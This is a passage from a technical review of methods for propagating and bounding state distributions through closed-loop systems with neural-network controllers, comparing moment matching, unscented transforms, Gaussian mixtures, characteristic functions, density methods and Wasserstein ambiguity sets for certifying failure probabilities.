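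Kuang and Lin tested their moment-matching formulas on 36 random networks with several hidden layers. Their error metric was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For inputs with a large variance, the median error of linearization, which replaces the network with its tangent at the mean, was about 340 times that of moment matching. They compared each result with a normal distribution that had the true mean and covariance, so the test measured the accuracy of the moments but not of the tails. Kuang and Lin also prove that, as the input variance shrinks, the error of moment matching falls faster than that of linearization. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and covers averages of smooth functions of the output. It therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks or the probability of an unsafe state, because ReLU is not smooth and the change from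 safe to unsafe is a jump.

*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) applies a network repeatedly over time, using a linearization that is exact as long as the uncertainty doesn't switch any unit on or off. In the running example, this condition holds throughout the lane. At x = 1, though, the tangent isn't defined. The slope on the left gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million of exceeding 1, while the slope on the right happens to give the correct probability, 0.0062.

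Errors in the variance can also build up over time. Kuang and Lin tested this on the Lorenz system, a simplified, chaotic model of atmospheric convection, by repeatedly predicting the next state and correcting the prediction with a noisy measurement. Regions that should have contained the true next state 95% of the time contained it 98.5% of the time with moment matching, but only 5.9% of the time with linearization. In a second experiment, a controller used such estimates to keep a system steady. Compared with perfect knowledge of the state, its control cost was 6% higher with moment matching and about 31,000 times as high with linearization. However, the 95% regions from moment matching contained the true state only 90.4% of the time in this experiment.

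### The unscented transform

The unscented transform represents the distribution by a few deterministic inputs, called sigma points, runs each one through the real network, and calculates a weighted mean and covariance from the outputs. It therefore needs no separate formulas for the activation function. *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (2024) gives the typical minimum as 2d+1 points for d variables, so a system with 12 state variables needs only 25 network evaluations per step.

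Three settings determine the placement and weights of the points. With the settings in *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) and one state variable, the central point has zero weight and the other two lie one standard deviation from the mean. For the initial distribution with mean 1, these two points are 0.8 and 1.2. The noiseless loop maps them to 0.4 and 0.7, which gives a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15. These are close to the exact values of 0.540 and 0.153 and take very little computation. A normal distribution with the estimated mean and standard deviation has a probability of 0.0013 above 1, so the tail probability is wrong by the same factor as before.

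The unscented transform ignores what the controller does away from the sigma points. Once the running example has settled in its lane, these points are at about −0.23 and 0.23, so a faulty controller that steered the wrong way whenever the offset exceeded 0.5 would produce exactly the same result. Kuang and Lin give a more extreme example, in which a sine function is zero at every sigma point and the method therefore calculates zero variance for the output.

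In random networks with large input variance, a 1995 version of the transform had a median error about 33 times that of moment matching, and a 2002 version had one about 2,000 times as large as moment matching's. On the Lorenz system, the 95% regions from the 1995 version contained the next state 50.5% of the time. In the control experiment, at least, the rule for using measurements explains part of the gap. The control cost with the 1995 version was originally 10,200 times the cost with perfect knowledge of the state, and recalculating the covariance after each measurement reduced this to 10.2 times.

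### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture can represent an asymmetric distribution, which a single normal distribution can't. The mixture method splits the distribution into narrow normal components, propagates each one through the loop by moment matching or the unscented transform, and takes the weighted sum of the results. *Nonlinearity and Uncertainty Informed Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixture Splitting* (2024) explains that splitting helps because a function that is nearly linear over the spread of a normal distribution produces a nearly normal output. Most narrow components cover a region where the function is nearly linear.

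The components don't stay narrow, however, because every step adds noise to each of them, so one has to split them again and usually merge some to limit their number. There is no agreed rule for this. *An Efficient 1 Iteration Learning Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Model* (2023) reviews several proposals for when to split and how to update the weights.

Figueiredo and colleagues use a version that is easier to analyse. They divide the state space into cells, calculate how much probability the current mixture gives to each cell, and treat that probability as if it all sat at one representative point. The loop maps each point to a single new state, and adding the noise gives a normal component centred there.

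For example, seven cells can cover the starting distribution with mean 1. Their representative points are 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 1.6. Each cell is 0.2 wide except the outermost two, which extend to infinity. The point at 1.6 has a weight of 0.0062, and the loop sends it to 1.1. The table gives the state distribution after one step, including the noise.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above 1 | Share above 1.5 |
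|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.540 | 0.252 | 0.039 | 0.00020 |
| Moment matching | 0.540 | 0.252 | 0.034 | 0.00007 |
| Unscented transform | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.00007 |
| Mixture of seven | 0.538 | 0.256 | 0.042 | 0.00023 |

The noise hides much of moment matching's error near the edge of the lane, where its estimate is now only about 13% too low. Further out, at 1.5, the estimate is still too low by a factor of three. The mixture's mean and standard deviation are slightly less accurate than moment matching's, but its tail is much more accurate.

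Doubling the number of cells makes calculating the new weights take about four times as long, because it requires finding the probability that every component gives to every cell. The number of cells in a regular grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Figueiredo and colleagues use fewer cells by making them small only where there is a lot of probability, and typically begin with about 1% of the probability in each. This is sensible for describing the distribution as a whole, but if failures have a probability of 10⁻⁵, they may all fall into a small part of one cell, and the cell's single representative point then gives little information about them.

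### Characteristic functions

The characteristic function of a random number x is φ(s) = E[e^(isx)], the average of a wave with frequency s (i is the square root of −1). It contains the same information as the distribution, just as a sound's frequencies contain the same information as its waveform. It exists even for distributions with no mean or variance, which moment matching can't handle. It also makes noise easy to add, because the characteristic function of a sum of independent random numbers is the product of their characteristic functions.

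Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, use this to follow a distribution through a network. A linear layer requires only rescaling, shifting and multiplying. For a ReLU, they start from the fact that e^(is·ReLU(x)) equals e^(isx) when x is positive and 1 otherwise. Taking the average gives

φ₊(s) = ½[1 + φ(s)] + (i/2)[H(s) − H(0)],

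where φ₊ belongs to the ReLU's output and H is the Hilbert transform of φ, an integral that one can approximate by a finite sum. After the last layer, another Hilbert transform turns the characteristic function back into probabilities. The work grows in proportion to the number of frequencies times the number of terms in each sum.

In their 2022 preprint, Pilipovsky and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 random networks, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. The inputs had Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean. The output was required to be at least zero. In the trial they show in detail, the probability of meeting this requirement was 23.6% according to the method and 27.9% according to sampling. The preprint also lists the average error for different settings.

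| Frequencies | Terms setting | Average error in probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.101 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.021 to 0.026 | 17.5 to 18.7 |

The error levels off at about two percentage points. One likely reason is that Pilipovsky and colleagues multiply the characteristic functions of the individual neurons, which is correct only if the neurons are independent, and neurons that share inputs are not. In the running example, clip(x) is the difference of two ReLUs of the same x, minus 1. For the start at mean 1, treating the two ReLUs as independent would give clip(x) a 37.5% chance of exceeding 1, even though its maximum is 1. A finer grid wouldn't fix this. Tracking the dependence between ten neurons would take a ten-dimensional grid.

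Their second network had five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the calculation took about 15 seconds. The calculated distributions of individual neurons were close to those from 10,000 samples, except for visible errors at zero. A ReLU turns every negative input into exactly 0, and the numerical method is inaccurate at the resulting jump.

For the Cauchy inputs, Pilipovsky and colleagues also estimated the level that the output exceeds 95% of the time. In the trial shown, their estimate was −22.7 and the true level was −17.4. A sampling method with 501 samples gave −75 in its best attempt and −3,298 on average. This comparison is less favourable to the characteristic function than it looks, because the sampling method was designed to be wrong at most once in 100,000 uses, whereas the characteristic function came with no guarantee for the final answer. The reference values themselves came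 from ordinary sampling, which takes little compute for a network of this size. Both experiments also cover only a single pass through a network. Analysing a closed loop would require repeating the calculation at every step and keeping track of how the action depends on the state.

### Densities carried along trajectories

Without noise during the motion, the update is a pushforward alone, and one can follow the density along individual trajectories. When the loop in the running example halves all distances, for instance, the same probability occupies half the space, so the density doubles. In continuous time this becomes the Liouville equation,

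∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρF) = 0,

where ρ is the density and F gives the velocity of the state under the controller. Along a trajectory, the density changes at the rate −(∇·F)ρ. The divergence ∇·F measures how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart. If they move together, it is negative and the density rises.

The solution of the Liouville equation is the initial density at the starting point times a factor that depends only on the starting point and the elapsed time. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, trained a neural network to predict this factor and the future state. Training penalizes errors in the state and violations of the Liouville equation. Because the factor doesn't depend on how likely each starting point is, the network works for a new starting distribution without retraining.

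The method was tested on ten systems with 2 to 16 state variables, five of them with neural controllers, using 10,000 simulated trajectories for each. Its densities were closer to the reference than those from histograms or from kernel density estimation, which smooths the sampled points. For the systems with seven or more variables, its Kullback-Leibler divergence was 30% to 99.9% lower than that of kernel density estimation, and the histograms failed completely.

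To turn densities into probabilities, Meng and colleagues divided the starting states into regions on which their network is linear, and calculated a range of densities for each. This worked for only four of the ten systems. For a ground robot, the collision probability fell from about 4% to about 4 in a million as the standard deviation of the initial state shrank from 1.0 to 0.02. The ranges are not guaranteed bounds, because they use the starting density at the centre of each region instead of its highest and lowest values there, and ignore errors in the trained network.

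In *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States*, Meng, Qiu and colleagues (2022) replaced the regions with interpolation between sampled trajectories and compared the result with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the collision probability by counting collisions. In their test, a car followed a planned path past obstacles, with a collision probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ according to 50 million simulated trajectories. Counting gave no meaningful estimate until it had 64,000 trajectories, enough to produce about three collisions. The density method gave a usable estimate from 500 trajectories.

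However, the network used with those 500 samples was first trained on 40,000 simulated trajectories. The method was also slower per sample, taking 31.8 seconds for 512,000 samples, compared with 14.1 seconds for Monte Carlo. An estimate from 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds, in which Monte Carlo could have simulated roughly 70,000 trajectories at the rate above. The density method is therefore most useful when simulation is slow and the same system needs many estimates from different starting distributions.

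Route planning is one such case. Meng and colleagues let a planner change any section of the route with an estimated collision risk above 10⁻⁴, and tested it in 20 random environments. For the car, it found a route 94% of the time, with an average collision probability of 0.0025%. A planner that kept a fixed distance from obstacles found one 88% of the time, with a collision probability of 0.0125%. These results rest on Meng and colleagues' stated assumption that the network has learned the motion and the density perfectly.

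This form of the Liouville equation also leaves out noise that is drawn anew at every step, such as gusts of wind, because such noise mixes trajectories from different starting points and spreads the density out. A random quantity that stays fixed during a run, such as an unknown mass, can be included as an extra state variable. In the running example, the vehicle always starts at exactly 0 and all the randomness comes from noise at each step, so the method would predict that the vehicle never moves.

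## How can the error of an approximate state distribution be bounded?

Moment matching, Gaussian mixtures and the other approximations can come close to the true state distribution, but a small error in one test doesn't bound the error in the next. A guarantee requires a way to measure the distance between distributions and a bound on how much that distance can grow at each step. The bound can't depend on knowing the true distribution, which is unknown.

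### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Most experiments below use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages the squared distances and then takes the square root, so long moves count for more.

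The two can disagree completely. Suppose an approximation for the running example puts the vehicle at exactly 0.99, just inside its lane.

| True distribution | Total variation | Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 1.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| At 0.99, except that one run in 1,000 is 50 further out | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.58 |

In the first row, all the probability mass moves a tiny distance, so the Wasserstein distance is small even though the probability that the vehicle is outside the lane rises from 0 to 1. In the second row, very little mass moves, but it moves a long way.

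Total variation therefore limits the error in the probability of any event at that time step, including the event that the state is unsafe. A small Wasserstein distance alone doesn't, so getting a failure bound from it takes extra work. But when quantization replaces a continuous distribution with finitely many weighted points, the total variation distance between the two is always 1, however many points there are, because the continuous distribution gives those points probability 0 and the quantized one gives them probability 1. Adding points does reduce the Wasserstein distance.

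### Adding up total variation

The mixture method of Figueiredo and colleagues, which represents each cell of the state space by one point, gets around this problem by comparing distributions only after the noise has blurred them. The total variation distance between the true distribution and the mixture then satisfies

TV(t+1) ≤ TV(t) + Σ wᵢsᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the probability that the mixture gives to cell i, and sᵢ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distribution from the cell's representative point and the one from any other state in the cell. With one state variable and normal noise of standard deviation σ, sᵢ = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where d is the greatest distance between the noiseless next state from the representative point and the one from any other state in the cell.

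The proof splits the error into the part carried over from earlier steps and the part added by the current step. The carried-over part can't grow, because any probability the true distribution and the current mixture share is still shared after the exact update is applied to both. The current step adds error by treating every state in cell i as if it were the cell's representative point. This adds at most wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is the cell's share of the probability and sᵢ bounds the error within the cell.

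In the running example, the first step is exact because the vehicle starts at a single point. Suppose the cells after that are 0.2 wide. A state is then at most 0.1 from the centre of its cell, and the loop halves this distance to 0.05. With σ = 0.2, sᵢ is about 0.10. Nine such steps add up to a bound of 0.90, which is useless because the distance between two distributions is never more than 1. Cells a tenth as wide reduce the total to 0.09, which is still far larger than the failure probability of 0.00012. Reducing the error to a tenth of the failure probability would take about 750,000 cells across the lane, and therefore more than 500 billion pairs of component and cell per step.

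Much of this accumulated error is an overestimate. If two vehicles have offsets that differ by 0.4, their current distributions are single points at a total variation distance of 1. One step later, the loop has halved the gap and the noise has spread the distributions so that they overlap, which reduces the distance to 0.38. The bound still carries the old error forward in full. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) criticize the earlier method in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, a later paper on general noise, because its bound grows linearly with time whatever the dynamics are and so is informative only over short horizons.

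Weak noise increases the error bound because neighbouring states then have clearly different next-state distributions. Figueiredo and colleagues observed this after a single step in experiments with an unstable two-variable system. Their algorithm starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly splits the cells that contribute most to the bound.

| Noise variance | Components at first | Bound | Components after five refinements | Bound |
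|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.020 | 31,070 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 124 | 0.061 | 59,660 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 115 | 0.205 | 112,994 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 127 | 0.471 | 127,220 | 0.020 |

For a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, the bound rose from 0.028 after one step to 0.198 after five. At that rate it would pass 1 after about 25 steps. Refinement helped a great deal, since an evenly spaced grid with the same number of cells gave a bound of 0.99 after one step. None of the test systems contained a neural network.

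*Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (2025) derives two total variation bounds on the same error, one that increases with time and one that decreases. Using whichever is smaller keeps the bound from growing forever. The derivation needs assumptions about the eigenvalues of the operator that updates the density, which would probably be hard to check for a control loop that contains a neural network.

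### Following an ambiguity set

Adams and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance instead. They propagate an ambiguity set, which contains all distributions within a radius θ of a reference Gaussian mixture. If the initial set contains the true distribution, the method guarantees that the updated set contains it at every later step. The radius can also cover uncertainty about the system, such as error in a noise distribution estimated from data.

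One step of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Quantize the current mixture. Choose a set of points, assign every state to the nearest one, and give each point the probability of its cell. The root-mean-square distance from a state to its point is the quantization error ε.
2. Send each point through the dynamics. This is exact, because it only means evaluating a function at finitely many points.
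3. Compress the result by merging nearby points, so that the mixture doesn't keep growing. A linear program finds the distance between the point sets before and after merging.
4. Add the noise, which turns the weighted points into the next mixture.
5. Enlarge the radius to cover the errors made on the way.

The first step requires choosing where to put the points. *discretize_distributions* (Adams, Alwash and Laurenti, 2025) describes a software package that looks up the best positions for a standard normal variable in a precomputed table, then stretches and rotates them to fit the distribution. It uses more points in directions with larger variance. For mixtures, the package groups the components by the peaks they belong to, to avoid covering the same region several times. The quantization error of such grids has a closed formula.

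For one normal variable, a single point leaves an error of one standard deviation, two points leave 0.60 standard deviations and ten leave 0.15.

The rule for the radius follows from the triangle inequality and the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The true distribution is within θ(k) of the mixture, and the mixture is within ε of the quantized points, so the true distribution is within θ(k) + ε of the points. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Any plan that moves the mass of one distribution onto the other therefore still works after the step, with every distance at most L times as long. After the step, the true distribution is within L·(θ(k) + ε) of the propagated points.

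Adding the same noise to both sides doesn't increase it further. If the true noise distribution is only known to be within θ(noise) of the assumed one, this amount comes on top:

θ(k+1) = θ(noise) + L·(θ(k) + ε).

Here θ(noise) is uncertainty about the noise distribution, not the strength of the noise, so strong noise with a known distribution has θ(noise) = 0.

Compression adds another error term to the bound, and because the merging happens after the dynamics, this term should be added in full. The printed algorithm of Adams and colleagues instead adds it to θ(k), which multiplies it by L. If they calculated their published radii this way, the radii for systems with L below 1 are somewhat too small to be guaranteed. The radii for systems with L of at least 1 are still valid.

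### Why the Lipschitz constant matters so much

Suppose L is below 1. Setting θ(k+1) = θ(k) in the recursion gives the fixed point

θ* = (θ(noise) + Lε) / (1 − L).

Each step multiplies the radius's distance from this fixed point by L, so the radius converges to the fixed point from any starting value. The radius stays finite even over an unlimited horizon, a property that the mixture method's total variation bound lacks. If the noise distribution is known exactly, using enough points makes the final radius as small as desired.

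When L is 1, each step adds θ(noise) + ε to the radius, so the radius grows linearly. When L is greater than 1, each step also multiplies the existing radius by L, so the radius grows like Lᵏ.

The choice of L matters in the running example, where three values are defensible. Inside the lane, the noiseless loop halves all distances, so L = 0.5. Outside the lane, the clipped controller reduces the size of the offset by a fixed 0.5, so the distance between two vehicles on the same side doesn't shrink. Over all states, the loop therefore has L = 1. Bounding the vehicle and the network separately gives L = 1.5, because x has slope 1 and π has slopes of up to 0.5 in size. This bound is larger because it does not account for the steering counteracting the offset.

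The table shows the resulting radius when the noise distribution is known and ε is 0.04, a value that ten well-placed points can achieve in the lane.

| L | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 4.5 | 266 |

The vehicle is the same in all three rows. The lane is only 2 wide, so the last row is worthless by step 10.

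Using 0.5 is legitimate here only because the linear formula and the network agree on whether and when a run first leaves the lane, so one can analyse the linear formula everywhere. In general, the constant has to hold for all states. The true distribution is known only to be in the ambiguity set, and that set includes distributions with a little mass very far away. (If the current distribution is known exactly, as it often is at the start, slopes within each cell are enough. That advantage lasts for one step.)

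The bound is loose even in the best row. With ten points and L = 0.5, it is 0.04, while the actual 2-Wasserstein distance between the mixture and the true distribution settles at about 0.001. The noise blurs the points, so small errors in their positions make little difference, but the recursion doesn't account for this.

The link between contraction and Wasserstein distance is older than these algorithms. *Intrinsic Contraction Theory and Stabilization of Probability Measures on the Wasserstein Space* (2026) credits Bouvrie and Slotine with showing that if the noise-free dynamics contract, the distance between state distributions can be bounded in continuous time. For nonlinear systems, though, using a single worst-case rate makes the bound looser than necessary. In *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows*, Baheri (2026) replaces that rate with an average of the local rates over the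 distribution, which gives a tighter bound for every nonlinear contracting system. The running example needs this kind of improvement because the vehicle spends nearly all its time where the slope is 0.5. Baheri's tests cover only one- and two-dimensional systems.

Adams and colleagues' full algorithm also has a way to soften the worst case. For each quantization point c, it looks for numbers α and β such that

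|f(x) − f(c)|² ≤ α|x − c|² + β

for every state x, where f stands for the whole noiseless update. The next radius is then θ(noise) plus the square root of α(θ(k) + ε)² + β, using the largest α of any point but only the *average* β, weighted by probability. With α = L² and β = 0, this is the simple recursion again. The gain comes from points in steep regions with little probability. Giving them a large β costs almost nothing on average and keeps them from raising α for everyone.

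The β term also makes the method usable when the dynamics jump. No finite L exists if two almost identical states can have clearly different next states. This happens whenever a network picks one of a few fixed commands, as in ACAS Xu, because a tiny change in the state can switch the command. One of Adams and colleagues' test systems has a similar jump. It rotates the state one way on the left of a line and the other way on the right. It therefore isn't contracting across the line, although they present it as an example of their convergence theorem.

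### The neural-network pendulum

The experiment closest to a neural-network-controlled system involves a pendulum with two state variables. Adams and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to predict the pendulum's next state, then treated the network's prediction plus noise as the system. The network doesn't choose actions, and there is no separate controller.

The table gives the radius after 20 steps, with a starting uncertainty and a noise uncertainty of 0.001 each.

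| Quantization points | 1 component | 5 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.492 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.423 | 0.391 |
| 1,000 | 0.424 | 0.392 | 0.355 |

Using a hundred times as many points and ten times as many components reduced the radius by only about a third. The smallest radius is still large compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.025 per step over both variables together.

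The next table shows what happened when the noise distribution was less certain. The starting uncertainty was again 0.001 and there were 100 points. For comparison, it includes a linear model of four connected water tanks, which does contract. (The paper gives ten mixture components for these results, but they match its other results for five.)

| Noise uncertainty | Water tanks | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
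| 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.423 |
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 0.610 |
| 0.1 | 0.748 | 2.488 |

Raising the noise uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the radius for the tanks by 0.355, about 3.9 times the increase in uncertainty. In the long run, the recursion gives a factor of 1/(1 − L), so 3.9 corresponds to an L of about 0.75.

For the pendulum, the same change added 1.878, or 20.9 times the increase. Adams and colleagues attribute this to exponential accumulation of the noise uncertainty, but the accumulation appears to be nearly linear over these 20 steps. Plain addition would give a factor of 20, and 20.9 corresponds to an L of about 1.004. Increasing the starting uncertainty by 0.099 raised the final radius by 0.108, which corresponds to the same L. An L this close to 1 has little effect over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps it would multiply the starting uncertainty by more than 50.

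The two uncertainties therefore account for only about 0.02 of the radii in the first pendulum table. The rest is quantization and compression error that the algorithm carries from step to step.

Adams and colleagues attribute the growing radii to the difficulty of calculating tight stretching factors for a neural network. Finding the exact factor is intractable, so they use bound propagation, which follows simple upper and lower limits through the layers. Each layer adds some slack, so the calculated factor can exceed 1 even if the network actually contracts. Part of the growth therefore comes from the analysis. The centres of the ambiguity sets looked very similar to simulated distributions in all their two-dimensional tests.

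A radius of θ directly guarantees that the true *mean* lies within θ of the mixture's mean. In another test, on a system that switches between several linear rules, Adams and colleagues use this guarantee to conclude that the expected position never enters an obstacle. That conclusion doesn't guarantee safety, because individual runs can still hit the obstacle when the mean misses it.

### What carries over to a closed loop

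The algorithm requires only a function that maps the current state to the next one. For a controlled system, that function is f(x, π(x)), so the same proof applies when the controller is a neural network. The algorithm passes the quantization points through the network, then through the vehicle model, and then applies the noise.

One should calculate the stretching factor for the network and the vehicle together, because separate bounds lose the correction that the controller makes. The first and last rows of the running example's table differ for this reason. A good controller may turn an unstable system into a contracting one, but an analysis that treats the controller's action as an unrelated input will not detect the contraction.

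Some studies analyze state distributions in loops with an actual neural controller, but the systems are tiny. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) computes an ellipsoid for the next state of a linear system whose controller has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. By comparison, the walking-robot controller that Zarei and colleagues tested by simulation has layers of 400 neurons.

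The controller can also help keep the radius small. In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026), an adaptive controller compensates for differences between the real system and its model. This provably keeps the true state distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the one the model predicts. A planner can use this distance as the radius of its ambiguity set. The resulting safety guarantee applies at each planning step where the planner finds a solution, but the paper leaves open how to ensure that it always finds one.

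### Noise that isn't simply added

Adams and colleagues assume that noise enters after the dynamics, which doesn't fit sensor noise. The 2025 method of Figueiredo and colleagues covers such cases by quantizing the state and the noise together. Each point pairs a possible state with a possible disturbance, and the dynamics map each pair to one next state. The approximation is a set of weighted points at every step, not a smooth mixture.

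A drawback of combining states with disturbances is that the points have to cover more dimensions. Pairing 100 states with 100 disturbances gives 10,000 points, and Adams and colleagues cite this as the reason for treating additive noise separately. The placement of the points matters more as the number of variables grows. In a one-step test with four variables and 1,000 points, the error bound was 0.21 with optimized positions and 0.62 with an evenly spaced grid.

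Figueiredo and colleagues compared their bounds over 50 steps with the actual error, which they estimated from 500,000 simulated samples. The systems were the water tanks, a version of the mountain car, and a single neural-network layer with three units, again used as the dynamics.

| System | Estimated error | Bound from L alone | Bound with α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer | 0.010 | 0.356 | 0.160 |
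| Water tanks | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Mountain car | 0.068 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 |

The first two systems contract, and their bounds level off at about 16 times the estimated error for the first and about 6 times for the second. For the tanks, α and β make no difference because a linear system has the same worst-case stretching factor everywhere.

The mountain car has an L of about 2, so the simple bound roughly doubles at every step. The car's position and speed stay within a fixed range, so the better method can set α to 0 and use the size of that range as β. This removes the exponential growth, but the resulting bound of 3.18 is still uninformative. The noiseless part of the motion always ends in a square whose opposite corners are 2.4 apart, so even two unrelated distributions can be at most 2.4 apart, plus a small allowance for noise. The approximation was accurate throughout, with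 an error of about 0.07.

### Planning with Gaussian mixtures

A controller can also use such approximations while it is running. In *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026) built one into model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again from the new state. Their formulation includes the control loop by writing the action as π(x, θ), where π is a fixed policy and the planner chooses its parameters θ (here not a radius). They therefore propagate the mixture through f(x, π(x, θ)). The policy π could be a neural network with smooth activation functions, but in the experiments it returned the planned action without feedback from the predicted state.

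Prattis and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a point that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles in a swirling flow, and on a planar robot that had to get as close as possible to a line without crossing it. The planner required each constraint to hold with 99% probability at every predicted step. They used only three quantization points and ran each controller against the same 20 disturbance sequences. The table covers the harder version of each task, in which the noise distribution had two peaks.

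| Task | Method | Average cost | Average worst violation | Time per plan (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Single normal distribution | 48.1 | 0.29 | 6.9 |
| Obstacles | 20 sampled scenarios | 42.6 | 0.17 | 136 |
| Obstacles | Gaussian mixture | 44.9 | 0.00 | 249 |
| Robot | Single normal distribution | 92.0 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Robot | 20 sampled scenarios | no valid run | 0.16 | 665 |
| Robot | Gaussian mixture | 86.8 | 0.07 | 483 |

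The mixture was the only method without violations in the obstacle task. In the robot task, it got closer to the line than the single normal distribution did, but had some violations. When the noise had one peak, the mixture avoided all violations in both tasks, and its cost in the obstacle task was 29.6, compared with 46.6 for the single normal distribution.

However, by the zero-failure rule, 20 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation is below about 14%. The method was also too slow to run in real time on both tasks in the table, one of which requires a new action every 100 milliseconds and the other every 300.

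The theory gives a stronger guarantee than these runs, but under conditions that the experiments didn't meet. Prattis and colleagues prove that with enough mixture components, any plan that satisfies slightly tightened constraints under the approximation also satisfies the original ones under the true distribution. The proof requires constraints that are linear in the state, which the elliptical obstacles are not, and three points may be too few. It also assumes a single plan carried out to the end, whereas the real controller replans after every step. The proof doesn't establish how often the resulting sequence of first steps violates a constraint. Prattis and colleagues name this gap as a likely reason the robot crossed its line more than they expected.

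## When does a bound on the distribution bound the probability of failure?

A certified state distribution has a guaranteed bound on its distance from the true distribution. A safety claim requires converting that distance bound into a bound on the probability of being unsafe at each time step, then combining the per-step bounds into a bound on the probability of failure over the whole horizon. Both operations can make the final bound much looser.

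### From distance to probability

With total variation, the true probability of failure is at most the approximate probability plus the bound on the distance. If the approximation gives the unsafe states a probability of 0.002 and the distance is at most 0.01, the true probability is at most 0.012. The resulting bound can therefore never be lower than the bound on the distance. In the running example, the mixture method with cells 0.02 wide had an error bound of 0.09 after ten steps. At best, it can certify that the probability of the vehicle being outside its lane at step 10 is at most about 9%, while the true probability is about 1.5 in 100,000.

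Keeping the vehicle further from the edge wouldn't reduce the 0.09. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when every move counts the same, whatever its length. In the worst case, 9% of the probability moves from the middle of the lane to the outside, and the total variation is no larger than if it had moved by a millimetre.

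In the ordinary Wasserstein distance, longer moves count for more, so a safety margin does help. Suppose the ρ-Wasserstein distance between the true distribution P and the approximation P̂ is at most θ, where ρ is the power to which the length of each move is raised before averaging (2 for the 2-Wasserstein distance). By definition, there is then a coupling, or pairing of each true state X with an approximate state X̂, for which the average of |X − X̂|^ρ is at most θ^ρ.

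Now choose a margin r. If X is unsafe, either X̂ lies within r of the unsafe set, or X and X̂ are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability that they are more than r apart is at most (θ/r)^ρ. Therefore

P(unsafe) ≤ P̂(within r of the unsafe set) + (θ/r)^ρ.

A larger margin reduces the last term but increases the one before it, because more of the approximate distribution then counts as unsafe.

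Adams and colleagues report radii for their neural-network pendulum, not failure probabilities, but the formula converts radii into failure probabilities. Their smallest radius after 20 steps was 0.355, with ρ = 2. With a margin of 1, this radius adds 0.355² = 0.126 to the bound. The table shows the margin needed for smaller additions, and includes the running example with a radius of 0.04, which is achievable with ten quantization points.

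| Added to the bound | Margin, pendulum | Margin, running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 35.5 | 4 |

If the pendulum's angle is in radians, a full turn is only 6.3, so a margin of 11 is of no practical use. A radius of 0.355 is enough to show that the pendulum is probably not in some distant region at step 20, but not that the probability of failure is as low as one in a thousand.

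With a higher ρ, the added term would shrink faster as the margin grows. At ρ = 4 and the same radius, keeping the term to 0.001 requires a margin of 2.0 instead of 11.2. But the same radius may not be valid at a higher ρ, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions never decreases as ρ increases and can get much larger.

### Is the inequality to blame?

Markov's inequality is often loose. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives the exact value of the highest probability that any distribution in the ambiguity set can assign to the unsafe set. The method enlarges the unsafe set until moving all the probability in the added zone into the unsafe set would use up the whole budget θ^ρ. The worst-case probability is the probability that P̂ assigns to the enlarged set.

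When the approximation has finitely many points, the calculation needs no optimization. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) use it in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* to check whether a robot's planned path is safe. They sort the points by distance from the obstacle and move the nearest ones into it until the budget runs out.

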